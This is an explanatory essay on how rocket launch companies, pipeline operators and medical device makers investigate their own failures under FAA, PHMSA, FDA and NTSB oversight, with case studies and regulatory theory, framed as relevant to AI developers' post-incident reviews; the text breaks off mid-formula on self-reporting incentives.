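# How well regulated companies investigate their own failures, and what that record means for AI developers

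## What it means for a company to investigate itself

Between 2000 and early 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private rocket launches, had the lead in investigating 49 launch failures. It let the company that launched the rocket run the investigation in all 49 cases. These figures come from *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. The audit covered 433 flights and 50 failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, led the investigation of the remaining failure, which killed a crew member.

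Companies still lead investigations into their own launch failures. In May 2026 the FAA required SpaceX to lead an inquiry into the twelfth flight of its Starship rocket (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). On November 15, 2026, a Vulcan rocket failed to deliver a set of Amazon satellites to orbit. Two days later its operator, United Launch Alliance, announced that it would lead the investigation, with the FAA involved at every step and approving the final report (ULA, *Vulcan Leo 1 updates*, 2026).

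A self-investigation is an inquiry led by the company that operated or made what failed. Pipeline operators and makers of medical devices carry out self-investigations. An incident here means any reportable failure, which is called a "mishap" in commercial space, an "accident" or "incident" in pipelines, and an "adverse event" in medical devices. AI developers have begun to publish comparable post-incident reviews, in which they give their own account of an incident, its causes and the changes they made afterwards.

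The worry about all of these is that the company has a stake in the findings. NTSB officials told GAO that this is inherent when launch companies lead their own investigations. The companies replied that nobody else knows their rockets as well. Both points are true, and much depends on how an inquiry is set up.

### Who can lead the inquiry

In the simplest arrangement, a company investigates alone. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), companies in process industries usually choose their own investigation method and write it into their procedures. They also decide which incidents get a formal analysis, which get a quicker look, and which only go into a database for spotting trends. When an incident causes serious injuries or might bring in a regulator, the legal department often takes over management of the investigation. The cases that matter most to the public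 may therefore be handled by people whose job is to limit the company's liability.

Some launch companies try to make their internal investigations somewhat independent. One told GAO that it separates staff who worked on the failed program from those who investigate it. Another usually appoints a lead investigator from a separate safety unit, and a third chooses a senior manager with enough authority to pursue any line of inquiry. These precautions are sensible, but GAO learned of them from the companies themselves, and the investigators still work for the firm.

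A supervised self-investigation adds a legal duty to investigate and a regulator that can see the work and decides whether to accept the result. Commercial space works this way. FAA officials told GAO that they keep ultimate authority over the investigation even when the company leads it, and that they decide case by case whether it should lead. In practice, the company seems to lead unless somebody dies. The FAA's written procedures based the decision only on the "nature and consequences" of the failure, and GAO recommended that the agency write down its criteria. In September 2025 the FAA sent documents showing that its regulations authorize license holders to lead, but GAO found no criteria in them and kept the recommendation open.

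A company can also hire an outside expert, known as a commissioned investigator, to conduct the inquiry, sometimes subject to the regulator's approval. FAA's *Part 450 Mishap Plan* (2021), which is guidance for launch companies, allows for this and tells them to define in advance the responsibilities of anyone "retained to conduct, or participate in," an investigation. A commissioned investigator brings an outside perspective but still has the company as a client.

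In an outside review, people from outside the company examine what happened, on terms the company has agreed to. Those terms can determine which records the reviewers see, how long they have and what they may publish. Even reviewers who take no money from the company may see only what it chooses to show them.

The regulator could investigate instead of the company. The FAA has the legal power to do so, and the company would then neither choose nor pay the investigators. But a regulator has its own stake in the outcome because it approved the activity that went wrong, and the FAA also has a statutory duty to promote the commercial space industry. In the one fatal accident in GAO's count, Scaled Composites' SpaceShipTwo broke up over California in October 2014. The NTSB found, among other things, that the FAA's review of the flight permit was deficient because it failed to recognize hazards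 from human error. If the FAA had led that inquiry, it would have had to reach this conclusion about itself.

The last kind is the independent investigation, run by a body that the company neither chooses nor pays and that can compel evidence. The NTSB is the standard American example. It can issue subpoenas, and it publishes its reports and recommendations as far as the law allows. It is independent of companies but still exposed to politics. The board is supposed to have five members, three from the president's party and two from the other. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration fired one member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, and that the board, with a new appointee, was set to be split 2-2.

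### How the NTSB uses companies without letting them decide

Even an independent investigator needs the company's engineers. The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in rail, highway, marine and pipeline transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It manages this by designating other organizations, typically the manufacturer, the operator or a union, as "parties" to an investigation. A party must have technical knowledge that the investigators need. The law makes the FAA a party to every aviation case, and the NTSB chooses the others. In the SpaceShipTwo investigation, the parties were the FAA, Scaled Composites, Virgin Galactic and Butler Parachutes.

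Everyone who represents a company in an NTSB investigation must sign the board's *Certification of Party Representative*, and neither the company nor its representative may withhold relevant information from the board. Lawyers and people who represent insurers or claimants may not participate, which is the reverse of what AIChE describes in companies' internal investigations. Participants need the lead investigator's approval to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation.

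Company experts join groups that each document one aspect of the accident under an NTSB chairman. The members sign the group's field notes and write down any objection they can't resolve. The chairman then drafts a factual report, and the parties check it for accuracy. After that, the companies may submit proposed findings and recommendations to a public file, but they don't help write the analysis, the probable cause or the safety recommendations. NTSB (2024) reserves those for the agency, whose staff analyze the evidence separately and whose board members vote on the cause.

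The NTSB does enforce these rules, at least the ones about publicity. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished information about the door plug that had blown out of a 737 Max 9 that January, along with opinions about the cause. The NTSB let Boeing keep its party status but cut off its access to the investigative file and barred it from questioning other participants at the coming hearing (NTSB, *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, 2024). After the crash of UPS Flight 1354, the board went further and removed both the airline and its pilots' union from the investigation for publishing their own analyses (AVweb, *NTSB Bars UPS And Pilots Union From Investigation*).

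*Safety in the Skies*, a report by the policy research institute RAND, concluded that the party arrangement works well under most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity. The remaining weakness is probably in how the board gets its facts. With 400 staff, it relies on the companies for much of its technical evidence, and a rule against withholding information helps only if somebody notices when a company breaks it. Still, the company that knows how the machine works does not also decide why it failed, as it would if it investigated itself.

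### Proximate cause, root cause and corrective action

Investigations can differ in how far they trace the causes of a failure. The proximate cause is the immediate event that set off the failure, such as a cracked weld. The root cause is the underlying reason that event could occur, often a decision or practice inside the organization. A corrective action, which FAA documents also call a "preventative measure," is a change the company makes to keep the failure from happening again. In the pipeline industry, the regulator can order an operator to produce a formal cause report, called a root cause failure analysis.

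FAA officials gave GAO the example of a launch company, unnamed in the audit, that investigated its own failure. The company found that a piece of hardware had not been qualified for flight, meaning that no testing had shown it was fit to fly. The finding was valid, but the FAA sent the company back to ask what it could have done differently when it qualified the hardware. Officials said that if the company had tested the final assembly, it would probably have discovered the fault before the flight.

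The right repair depends on the answer. If the problem is the part, the company can replace it or run the missing tests. If the problem is how the company decides what to test, the remedy is to test final assemblies routinely, which would protect other hardware as well. The example also shows what supervision can add, since the regulator asked the further question. But it is only one case, told by officials describing their own work.

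The root cause of a failure is not always obvious. FAA guidance defines a root cause as an event or condition, mainly organizational, without which the mishap would not have happened. Many things can meet that definition at once. In an example from the guidance, a loose fuel line leaks and starts a fire in flight. The loose line is the proximate cause, and a root cause may be that a technician failed to tighten and secure a nut. But the technician may have ignored a sound procedure, followed a bad one, or worked in a company where nobody checked the job afterwards. Poor training, staff changes or a moment's distraction may also have contributed.

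The FAA advises companies to keep asking why a failure happened, and expects that this will usually lead to an organizational cause. But a company investigating itself decides when to stop asking, and it is more comfortable to stop at "the technician made a mistake" than at "we never checked the technician's work." Where it stops can favor the company even if every fact in the report is correct.

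### Bias, completeness and learning

Whether self-investigation works breaks down into separate questions, and evidence that settles one of them may say little about the others.

Bias is a systematic tilt in findings towards what suits the investigator or whoever pays for the investigation. A single report that wrongly blames a supplier could be an honest mistake, so detecting bias requires comparing investigators who have a stake with investigators who don't, on the same facts or the same failure. It would be evidence of bias if companies kept settling on the explanations that hurt them least, such as a supplier's bad part or one careless worker, while outsiders kept finding faults in design or management. If the two groups mostly agreed, or disagreed in no particular direction, that would be evidence against bias. The NTSB's complaint about Boeing's press briefing gives an idea of what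 to look for. The board said Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual who worked on the door plug, when it was looking for the probable cause.

A narrow report isn't necessarily biased, however. The FAA is concerned with risk to the public and does not try to ensure that missions succeed. A launch company may leave a commercial problem out of its report just because the FAA didn't ask about it.

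Completeness covers whether companies report their incidents, trace them to root causes, and let other people read the findings. Evidence for it would be company reports that match an outside record and name the practice behind the failure, in a form others can use. Evidence against it would be incidents that appear only in outside records, reports that stop at the broken part, or findings that never leave the regulator's files. Assurances from people who depend on the same reports are much weaker evidence. For example, FAA officials told GAO that they did not believe a launch company had ever failed to report a compliance problem it found while investigating a mishap. They may be right, but they wouldn't know about a violation that a company had successfully hidden.

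Learning means a measurable fall in later failures, at the same company or at others. A list of corrective actions shows what a company plans to do, and proof that it carried them out is better evidence, but neither shows that failures fell. The best evidence would be a larger drop after investigations than at comparable companies that investigated less thoroughly or not at all. Repeated failures from the same root cause would count against learning, as would a failure rate that stayed flat while reports accumulated.

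Comparing failure rates before and after an investigation can be misleading. New rocket designs fail more often in their early flights, and data from the space insurer AXA XL, reproduced by GAO, show the failure rate declining over the first ten. Investigations and practice presumably each explain some of that improvement, but the failure rates alone don't show how much.

An investigation can have either of these qualities without the other. AIChE notes that a limited investigation, which deals only with the direct causes, can still make those causes less frequent. Finding and fixing root causes can reduce whole categories of incident. The launch company with the unqualified hardware could have stopped at its first answer, tested that one part properly and perhaps never had trouble with it again. Its report would have been incomplete, but the company would still have learned something about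 that part.

A company can also write a candid report and change nothing. It can admit that it skipped a test, identify the management decision behind it, and then skip the next test too. The FAA requires launch companies to carry out their fixes before flying again unless it approves otherwise, but in 2023 its officials told GAO that they were still developing a way to verify that companies had fully carried out every fix. An honest team can also fail to find the root cause because the evidence was destroyed with the rocket.

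Lessons from an investigation may also stay inside the company. In 2010 the FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons from launch failures, but the companies chose not to take part. Some worried about trade secrets, others about penalties and bad publicity. Companies do occasionally share what they learn. One launch company discovered that an oxidizer, the chemical that lets rocket fuel burn without air, was incompatible with titanium tubing and plumbing. It worked with NASA to test when the equipment could explode, and the two then published specifications to warn the rest of the industry about this previously unknown danger.

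## The rules for rocket, pipeline and medical device failures

US law requires launch companies, pipeline operators and makers of medical devices to investigate their own failures, but what it expects of the regulator varies much more. The FAA has to be satisfied before a rocket can fly again after a failure. When a medical device fails, the company usually keeps selling it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may never look at the investigation. The regulator's role in pipeline failures falls somewhere in between and depends largely on whether it issues an order.

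### Rockets: a plan approved in advance

To get a launch license, a company must submit a plan for reporting, responding to and investigating mishaps, under section 450.173 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). The plan must set out who will do each job. FAA guidance adds that it should describe the investigating team, the method for finding root causes and a way to record dissenting opinions. Changing the procedures later requires a change to the license. The FAA does not prescribe a method of investigation, so companies choose their own steps.

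FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* lists nine kinds of event that count as a mishap. Some involve harm or danger to people, such as a serious injury or hazardous debris that lands outside the planned area. Others involve equipment, such as the malfunction of a safety-critical system or the unplanned loss of a rocket. A failure of the company's safety organization or procedures also counts, even if the rocket works perfectly. The broadest kind is failure to complete a launch or reentry as planned, so a flight that harms nobody can still lead to an investigation.

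An explosion does not count as a mishap under this list if it happens outside the licensed activity. In April 2019 a SpaceX vehicle blew up during a launchpad test. According to GAO, the FAA did not treat the explosion as a mishap because the company was testing vehicles generally and had not yet picked one to fly.

A company can also agree with the FAA in advance that certain damage is an acceptable result of a test. Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9* describes the exceptions the agency approved for that flight. They included a failure of the booster's grid fins (which steer it on the way down), a hard water impact caused by too little engine thrust, and a failure of the upper stage's heat shield or flaps during reentry. The exceptions did not cover everything that went wrong, and the FAA still required an investigation. Exceptions are reasonable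 for an experimental rocket that the company half expects to break, but they mean that the company and its regulator negotiate before a flight which failures the company must investigate.

After a mishap, the company must notify the FAA immediately if anyone has died or suffered a serious injury, and within 24 hours otherwise. It must send a preliminary written report within five days, covering the sequence of events, where hazardous debris landed, the cost of any damage and anything that might affect the safety of similar vehicles. The final report has no deadline, but the FAA expects simple investigations to take weeks and complex ones several months.

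The duty to look for a root cause is fairly new. The FAA first treated it as good practice, then wrote it into internal procedures that bound its own staff but not the companies. New regulations made it a legal obligation in 2021, but companies with older licenses could operate under the previous rules until March 10, 2026. FAA (2026) announced a week later that all licensing would now follow the new rules. The requirement has therefore covered the whole industry for less than a year.

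### What the FAA sees and what it accepts

After the FAA authorizes a company to lead its own investigation, it emails the company its expectations. GAO found that these include notice of the company's investigation meetings and access to them, regular updates, access to records and data, and a review of the results. FAA staff may also visit the site. NTSB officials told GAO that the board has observed almost all of these investigations too.

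How closely the FAA gets involved depends on the mishap and on the company's experience. FAA officials described three cases in which they took a closer role than usual, for reasons such as a safety system being involved or a launch company using a flight analysis that the agency had not approved. An executive at another company said the FAA gave it a broad goal, public safety, and let it structure the investigation as it wanted. FAA officials told GAO that about 11 percent of mishaps had led to findings of related noncompliance.

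FAA staff have usually followed the work and commented on a draft by the time the final report arrives, so they generally expect to approve it. One launch company told GAO that the review was perfunctory. That could mean that supervision happens early, when it can still change the direction of an investigation, or that the formal acceptance adds little. A count of how often the FAA sends companies back for more work would show which is right, but GAO gave only examples.

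The public sees much less, because the FAA does not publish the full reports. It recommends only that the final report include a summary the company can release, along with any minority report. The FAA's strictest rule on keeping evidence covers most kinds of mishap and requires a company to preserve all related records until the FAA says it can stop. The rule does not apply when the mishap consists only of losing a rocket or failing to complete a launch as planned, which may describe an ordinary launch failure over the ocean.

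### Flying again before the cause is known

A company's license remains active after a mishap, but the company normally can't fly that type of rocket again until the FAA has accepted the final report and the company has made its fixes. Since 2020, a company has been able to ask the FAA to let it fly sooner. The FAA described this to GAO as a "public safety determination," and its website now calls it a return to flight determination. If the FAA agrees, the rocket can fly while the investigation remains open.

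The company must show that it has identified and carried out measures to prevent a recurrence. It must also show either that the mishap did not endanger the public or that it has sufficiently reduced the danger. The FAA considers whether the rocket stayed within its normal flight path, whether it dropped unplanned debris, and how the company's safety organization and safety-critical systems performed. The FAA relies on the company to identify which systems are safety-critical.

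Under this arrangement, a company may have to prevent a failure from recurring before it knows the root cause, so in practice it must act on its best explanation so far. That is defensible if the only concern is public safety, because a rocket can fail for unknown reasons over an empty ocean without hurting anyone. It is less reassuring if the investigation is also supposed to make the company learn. Once the rocket is flying again, the company has lost one of its main reasons to finish the investigation quickly or to look beyond the fixes it has already made.

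The FAA adopted the practice after companies asked about it, and has encouraged them to use it. It had granted four requests by March 2023, the first after a battery failure caused a rocket to lose thrust and miss orbit. In September 2025 the agency gave GAO an evaluation of its whole mishap process and reported that it had added return-to-flight requirements to its standard procedures. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation, although the FAA had done the evaluation itself.

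Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, is an example of an early return to flight. After its seventh flight failed in January 2025, the FAA verified that SpaceX would carry out eleven corrective actions before the eighth. That flight, on March 6, also ended in an explosion over the Caribbean. Revill's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January 'Mishap' Investigations* reported the formal end of the Flight 7 investigation only after this second loss. The two flights may have failed for different reasons, so the second loss doesn't prove that the fixes were wrong, but it does show that the FAA's permission to fly gives little assurance that the rocket will work.

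### Starship Flight 12

The investigation of Flight 12 followed the usual process. SpaceX launched the rocket on May 22, 2026, in the first flight of a new version. About 1 minute and 42 seconds after liftoff, one of the booster's 33 engines went out, according to Spaceflight Now. The upper stage separated and, despite an engine failure, flew on to its planned splashdown in the Indian Ocean. The booster was supposed to fire its engines to turn back and then slow down for a soft landing in the Gulf, but it could not light all the engines it needed and hit the water hard.

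On May 27 the FAA announced that the booster's performance had "resulted in a mishap" and that SpaceX would have to investigate. The agency reported no injuries to the public and no damage to public property. It did not say which of the nine triggers applied or cite the upper stage's engine as a reason for the inquiry.

The FAA closed the investigation on July 13, 52 days after the flight. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reported that when the upper stage fired its engines to separate, it damaged the booster with heat and pushed it into an unexpected position. The FAA said that "erroneous engine alarm system settings" also contributed. Five engines failed to reignite for the landing. SpaceX identified four corrective actions, and the next Starship could launch as early as July 16, three days after the FAA closed the case.

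This account is quite informative about what happened inside the booster, but heat damage and wrong alarm settings are proximate causes. An outsider can't tell from it how the wrong settings got onto the rocket or whether anyone had checked them. SpaceX had to investigate root causes and may well have answered these questions in its report to the FAA. The public learned even less about the upper stage's engine. SpaceX wrote that it had made several modifications to address "the interconnected causes," but did not explain what they were.

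The FAA's mishap rules may change again. Smith (2026) reported in July that the agency would set up a committee to recommend changes to the regulations that contain them (*FAA Forming Committee to Weigh on Part 450 Licensing Rule Update*).

### Pipelines: a general duty and a special order

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates pipelines in the United States. It requires operators to have procedures for investigating failures, under section 192.617 of Title 49 for gas and section 195.402(c)(5) for oil and other hazardous liquids. This duty is broader than the one for rockets because it covers failures too small to report, but looser because operators do not normally need PHMSA to accept each investigation.

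The Kansas Corporation Commission's *Failure Investigations and Root Cause*, a set of slides by a federal transportation official, gives the thresholds for reporting. An oil spill counts as an accident if it reaches five gallons or involves a death, a hospitalization, an unintended fire or explosion, or more than $50,000 in property damage. For gas, the triggers include a death, an injury requiring a hospital stay, an unintended loss of 3 million cubic feet of gas, or property damage above a threshold that was $139,700 in 2023. An operator must also report any other gas event it judges significant.

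A pipeline operator fills in the accident form itself, generally within 30 days, and selects the apparent cause from a set of categories. It is therefore investigating its own failure at a time when it may know little more than where the pipe broke. If a later investigation finds a different cause, the operator should file a supplement.

The rules also require operators to work the lessons of a failure into their written procedures, training and maintenance. After a rupture, an operator must review a summary of the event every quarter until it finishes investigating. The slides list the usual goals after a failure as correcting the unsafe condition, restoring service and documenting the new installation, followed by "Oh, and maybe determine cause of failure." This is one official's joke to an audience, not a measurement, but the official also writes seriously in the notes that the investigation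 often comes second.

PHMSA has a stronger tool for serious cases, the corrective action order, which it can issue when it finds that continuing to run a pipeline would be hazardous without corrective measures. The order can limit pressure and require tests, repairs and a root cause failure analysis.

In December 2022, for example, a section of the Keystone oil pipeline ruptured in Kansas. The next day, PHMSA ordered the operator, TC Oil, to deliver a root cause failure analysis within 90 days. An independent firm "acceptable to the Director" of PHMSA's regional office had to supplement or facilitate the work. The analysis had to document how the investigators reached their decisions, all the contributing factors, and whether the lessons applied elsewhere on the company's system. In March 2023 PHMSA amended the order to list subjects the analysis had to consider, from weld design to earlier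 inspections and repairs.

The regional director approved a firm called RSI Pipeline Solutions, which wrote *RCFA for the Keystone Milepost 14 Release* (Flamberg, Amend and colleagues, 2023). The regulator could veto the choice of investigators, but the client commissioned them. According to the report's disclaimer, they worked from information the client provided and wrote the report for the client's exclusive use and benefit. The client also made the redactions in the public copy, pending PHMSA's review.

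RSI nonetheless set a demanding standard, counting only deficiencies in management or controls as root causes. It criticized the operator's own work, including its failure after construction to rerun a measuring tool that could have detected damage to the pipe. A company-funded report can contain findings the company would presumably have preferred to avoid.

### The Keystone rupture of April 2025

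Another part of Keystone ruptured on April 8, 2025, near Kathryn, North Dakota. South Bow had taken over as operator the year before. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) gives a detailed timeline.

At 7:42 that morning, an employee doing maintenance at a pump station heard a bang and saw oil spraying across the neighboring field. About a minute later, a South Bow employee triggered the station's emergency shutdown. The control room in Calgary began shutting down the whole pipeline 41 seconds later, and by 7:50 the company had isolated the broken section. About 3,500 barrels of crude oil escaped, and the total cost was $52.7 million. Nobody was hurt.

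PHMSA sent four accident investigators and three inspectors, and kept at least one investigator on site every day until April 16. Two of its inspectors went to Calgary to interview control room staff. On April 11 the agency issued a corrective action order that, among other things, required South Bow to have metallurgists analyze the broken pipe and to complete a root cause failure analysis.

On April 13, South Bow removed about 60 feet of pipe with a representative of the metallurgical firm Anderson & Associates present. The pieces left for the firm's laboratory in Houston on April 16, and South Bow restarted the pipeline that evening. PHMSA had reviewed the repair and restart plans and sent inspectors to watch the repairs. It required the company to cut the operating pressure by 20 percent, from 1,252 pounds per square inch when the pipe broke to a limit of 1,000. PHMSA also lowered the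 limit on other parts of the system with similar pipe.

Oil was therefore flowing again eight days after the rupture, before the laboratory had begun its tests. This resembles early return to flight for rockets, except that South Bow didn't have to show that it had prevented the same defect from recurring elsewhere. The pressure cut provided a margin of safety while the cause was still unknown, since lower pressure puts less stress on any remaining crack. Rocket operators don't have this option, because a rocket can't usefully fly at 80 percent of its normal operating level.

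PHMSA staff watched some of the laboratory tests in late April and early May. Anderson delivered its report on June 13. Blade Energy Partners, which South Bow had hired as an independent third party, completed the root cause failure analysis on September 15, just over five months after the order. PHMSA's own report is dated March 11, 2026, but the published copy is stamped July 9, so the public may not have been able to read it until 15 months after the spill. The agency lists both commissioned reports as confidential.

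PHMSA concluded that the rupture began with a manufacturing defect. In 2008 the pipe mill had welded the long seam out of line, which concentrated stress there. A crack formed during shipping, and pressure changes made it grow over 15 years of service until the steel gave way. Blade's calculations supported this sequence. They indicated that pressure changes alone could not have broken the pipe in that time, so a crack must have existed before the pipeline opened.

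PHMSA also concluded that Keystone's operators had no effective program for managing cracks, despite a history of failures that included a similar rupture in 2019. Two inspections in 2020 used a tool designed to detect cracks. Blade estimated that the crack already extended through 30 to 50 percent of the pipe wall by then, and the tool should have found it. PHMSA noted that the company could also have tested the line with high-pressure water but had not.

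PHMSA treated the manufacturing defect as the cause and the weak crack program as a contributing factor. That ranking is debatable, because the company couldn't undo a bad weld from 2008 but had 15 years to find the crack. Under RSI's definition from the 2022 case, the inspection program looks more like a root cause than the weld does. PHMSA did publish its criticism of the program, so readers can judge for themselves.

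As in the NTSB's party system, the regulator wrote the final account, but PHMSA depended heavily on firms that the company paid. PHMSA's own investigators interviewed five people, four of them South Bow employees. PHMSA also did not resolve every discrepancy in the material it received. Hydrogen makes steel less tough, and Blade found more of it in the ruptured pipe than in an unused length left over from construction. Yet the unused pipe was less tough than the pipe that had carried oil. PHMSA noted that the root cause report did not explain this, and its own report did not explain it either.

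### Medical devices: many reports and little supervision

Unlike a rocket that explodes in front of cameras, a heart monitor may fail in one hospital room, where the staff may not be sure whether the device or the patient's illness was to blame. The rules for medical devices therefore concentrate on getting information about failures to the manufacturer and from there to the FDA.

Part 803 of Title 21 requires a manufacturer to report when it becomes aware of information reasonably suggesting that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. User error counts as a possible contribution, so a company can't avoid reporting by blaming the person who used the device.

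Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report an event after any employee becomes aware of it. The deadline falls to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

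Part 803 also makes the manufacturer responsible for investigating each event and evaluating its cause. If the company can't supply complete information, it must explain why and describe its efforts to get the missing information. If the report is due before the investigation is finished, the company files it anyway and sends a supplement within 30 days of learning something new. Filing is not an admission that the device was at fault.

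Suppose an infusion pump, which delivers drugs at a controlled rate, stops in the middle of a dose. A nurse notices at once and the patient is unharmed. The hospital isn't obliged to report this, because there was no serious injury, but it complains to the manufacturer. The company has to decide whether the pump malfunctioned and whether another stoppage could seriously hurt someone. If both are true, it has 30 days to report. It will ask for the pump back, test it, and look for similar complaints. If the hospital has thrown the pump away, the company may not find the cause.

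A medical device manufacturer can decide not to report an event if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to it. This is a sensible filter, since patients often die near medical devices for unrelated reasons. But it means that a person who may work for the manufacturer makes the first assessment of cause, and that assessment can determine whether the regulator hears about the event.

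A second set of rules, in Part 820 of Title 21, covers what the company does with complaints in general. These rules were called the quality system regulation until February 2, 2026, when an amended version took effect as the Quality Management System Regulation. The amended version takes most of its requirements from ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers.

The basic duties have changed little. A manufacturer must evaluate complaints, investigate where necessary, and record its reasons when it decides not to. It must find the causes of defects, take corrective action in proportion to their effects, and check that the action worked. But the amendment removed the old rule's protection of internal quality audits and management reviews from routine inspection, so FDA inspectors can now compare what a company told the agency about a failure with what its own auditors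 told its managers. Companies may respond by writing less candid audits.

FDA inspectors can examine complaint files and corrective actions when they visit a factory, and the agency can ask for more information about a particular report. But it isn't required to decide whether to accept each investigation's findings, so devices don't quite fit the definition of supervised self-investigation. The agency receives so many reports that it probably couldn't make that decision for every one.

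A report also does not stop the company from selling the device. The manufacturer normally decides whether to correct or recall it, and must tell the FDA within ten working days if it takes either step to reduce a risk to health. The agency can order a recall in serious cases. Patients can keep using the device before the company or the regulator has found the root cause. This is sometimes the safer choice, since taking away a device that people need can also hurt them.

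The FDA publishes medical device reports in a searchable public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), after removing trade secrets and personal information. Rockets have no comparable database. MAUDE entries often include the manufacturer's short account of what it found, but the full investigation files stay with the company. A report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm. MAUDE also can't show how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the database doesn't record how many devices are in use.

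### The regimes compared

The FAA has the firmest control over when a company can resume operations, PHMSA conducts the most investigations itself, and the FDA publishes the most reports. The table's pipeline entries distinguish between the general duty and what PHMSA can require by order.

| | Rockets (FAA) | Pipelines (PHMSA) | Medical devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Any of nine events, including failure to complete a launch as planned; test damage agreed in advance is exempt | Any failure; reporting starts at set thresholds, such as five gallons of spilled oil | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred |
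| Deadlines | Immediate or 24-hour notice; preliminary report in 5 days; none for the final report | Accident form generally in 30 days; an order can set a date for the root cause failure analysis, such as 90 days | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days for urgent risks |
| Who leads | The company, under a plan the FAA approved earlier; the FAA or NTSB can take over | The company; an order can require an outside firm acceptable to PHMSA, which may also investigate | The manufacturer |
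| What the regulator sees | Meetings, data, drafts and the final report | The accident form; after an order, test results and the full analysis | The report, and company files on inspection or request |
| Who accepts the result | The FAA | Nobody routinely; PHMSA reviews analyses it has ordered | Nobody routinely |
| When operation resumes | After the FAA accepts the report and the company makes its fixes, or earlier if the FAA agrees | When the operator has made repairs; under an order, on PHMSA's terms, often at lower pressure | Sales usually continue unless the company or the FDA acts |
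| What the public can read | Short statements by the FAA and the company | Accident data and some PHMSA reports; the company's analysis may be confidential or redacted | Individual reports in MAUDE, without the underlying files |

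## Theory: why regulators allow it and what incentives predict

Regulators let companies investigate themselves mainly for practical reasons. FAA officials told GAO that each company's rocket design is so specialized that the agency lacks the resources to investigate failures in-house. They said that building that ability would be an immense undertaking and that investigations would take 10 to 20 times longer. Both the officials and the companies argued that finding a root cause takes intimate knowledge of the vehicle.

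The estimate is rough. GAO reports no calculation behind it, and the officials had some reason to make the job sound hard, since they were explaining why the FAA doesn't do it. But the FAA would probably struggle. Licensed launches grew by an average of 39 percent a year from 2016 to 2022, and the FAA cut its inspection teams for lower-risk launches from seven people to three to keep up. The same officials conceded that in-house investigations would be independent and might find more organizational causes.

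The company's knowledge is a good reason to involve its engineers, but the NTSB's party system does that without letting them write the conclusions. The cost argument is harder to answer, because someone at the agency would still have to understand each rocket well enough to write the analysis.

### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that companies police themselves under government supervision. Each company would write its own safety or accounting rules, which a regulator would approve or send back. The company would run its own inspection group, and breaking the company's rules would be an offense. Government inspectors would mostly check that the internal group was independent and tough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. Ayres and Braithwaite included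 a revised version of the article in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

Braithwaite, a criminologist who had interviewed executives at large international companies, thought companies could inspect more often and more thoroughly than governments. In 1968, an association of US securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers who didn't belong. At one Australian drug factory, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

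Company inspectors could also use methods that government inspectors had no legal authority to use. A quality manager suspected that laboratory staff were recording weak drug samples as full strength, so the manager slipped understrength samples into the tests to see whether anyone would notice.

Braithwaite concluded that companies may be more capable of regulating themselves but are "not necessarily more willing." The examples also involve a company checking on its junior staff. But an investigation that follows a failure to its root cause may have to examine the managers who commissioned it, and being an insider is less clearly an advantage there.

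The investigation plans that the FAA approves resemble Braithwaite's model, but they lack its legal duty to tell the regulator when management overrules compliance staff. FAA guidance suggests recording dissenting opinions, which is a weaker safeguard.

### Management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a broader family of rules that includes Braithwaite's proposal. Management-based regulation requires companies to analyze their own hazards and plan how to control them, instead of telling them which technology to use or what result to achieve. Meat processors, for example, must identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits for each point and record whether they stay within them.

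Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technical standard to suit them all and when the regulator can't easily measure the result it wants. Rockets fit both conditions. Their designs vary, and none of the 50 failures in GAO's count killed or seriously injured a member of the public, so a regulator can't tell from public harm which companies are safe and which have been lucky. Pipelines fit less well, because a regulator can at least count spills.

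The approach still depends on a regulator that can judge the company's work, and the early evidence on food was discouraging. The FDA visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line, which wasn't running on about half of the visits. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

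One problem with the resource argument is that an agency without the expertise to investigate a failure may also lack the expertise to notice a weak investigation. The FAA responds that its specialists in areas such as propulsion can ask the right questions without knowing every rocket. That may often be enough, but Coglianese and Lazer noted that the expertise a company uses to find a hidden hazard also helps it conceal that hazard.

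### When it pays to report

The regulator first has to hear about the failure. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled the choice of whether to report. Someone who has caused harm can report it and accept a certain penalty, or stay quiet and risk a larger one. If only the average cost matters, it pays to report when

penalty for reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty if caught.

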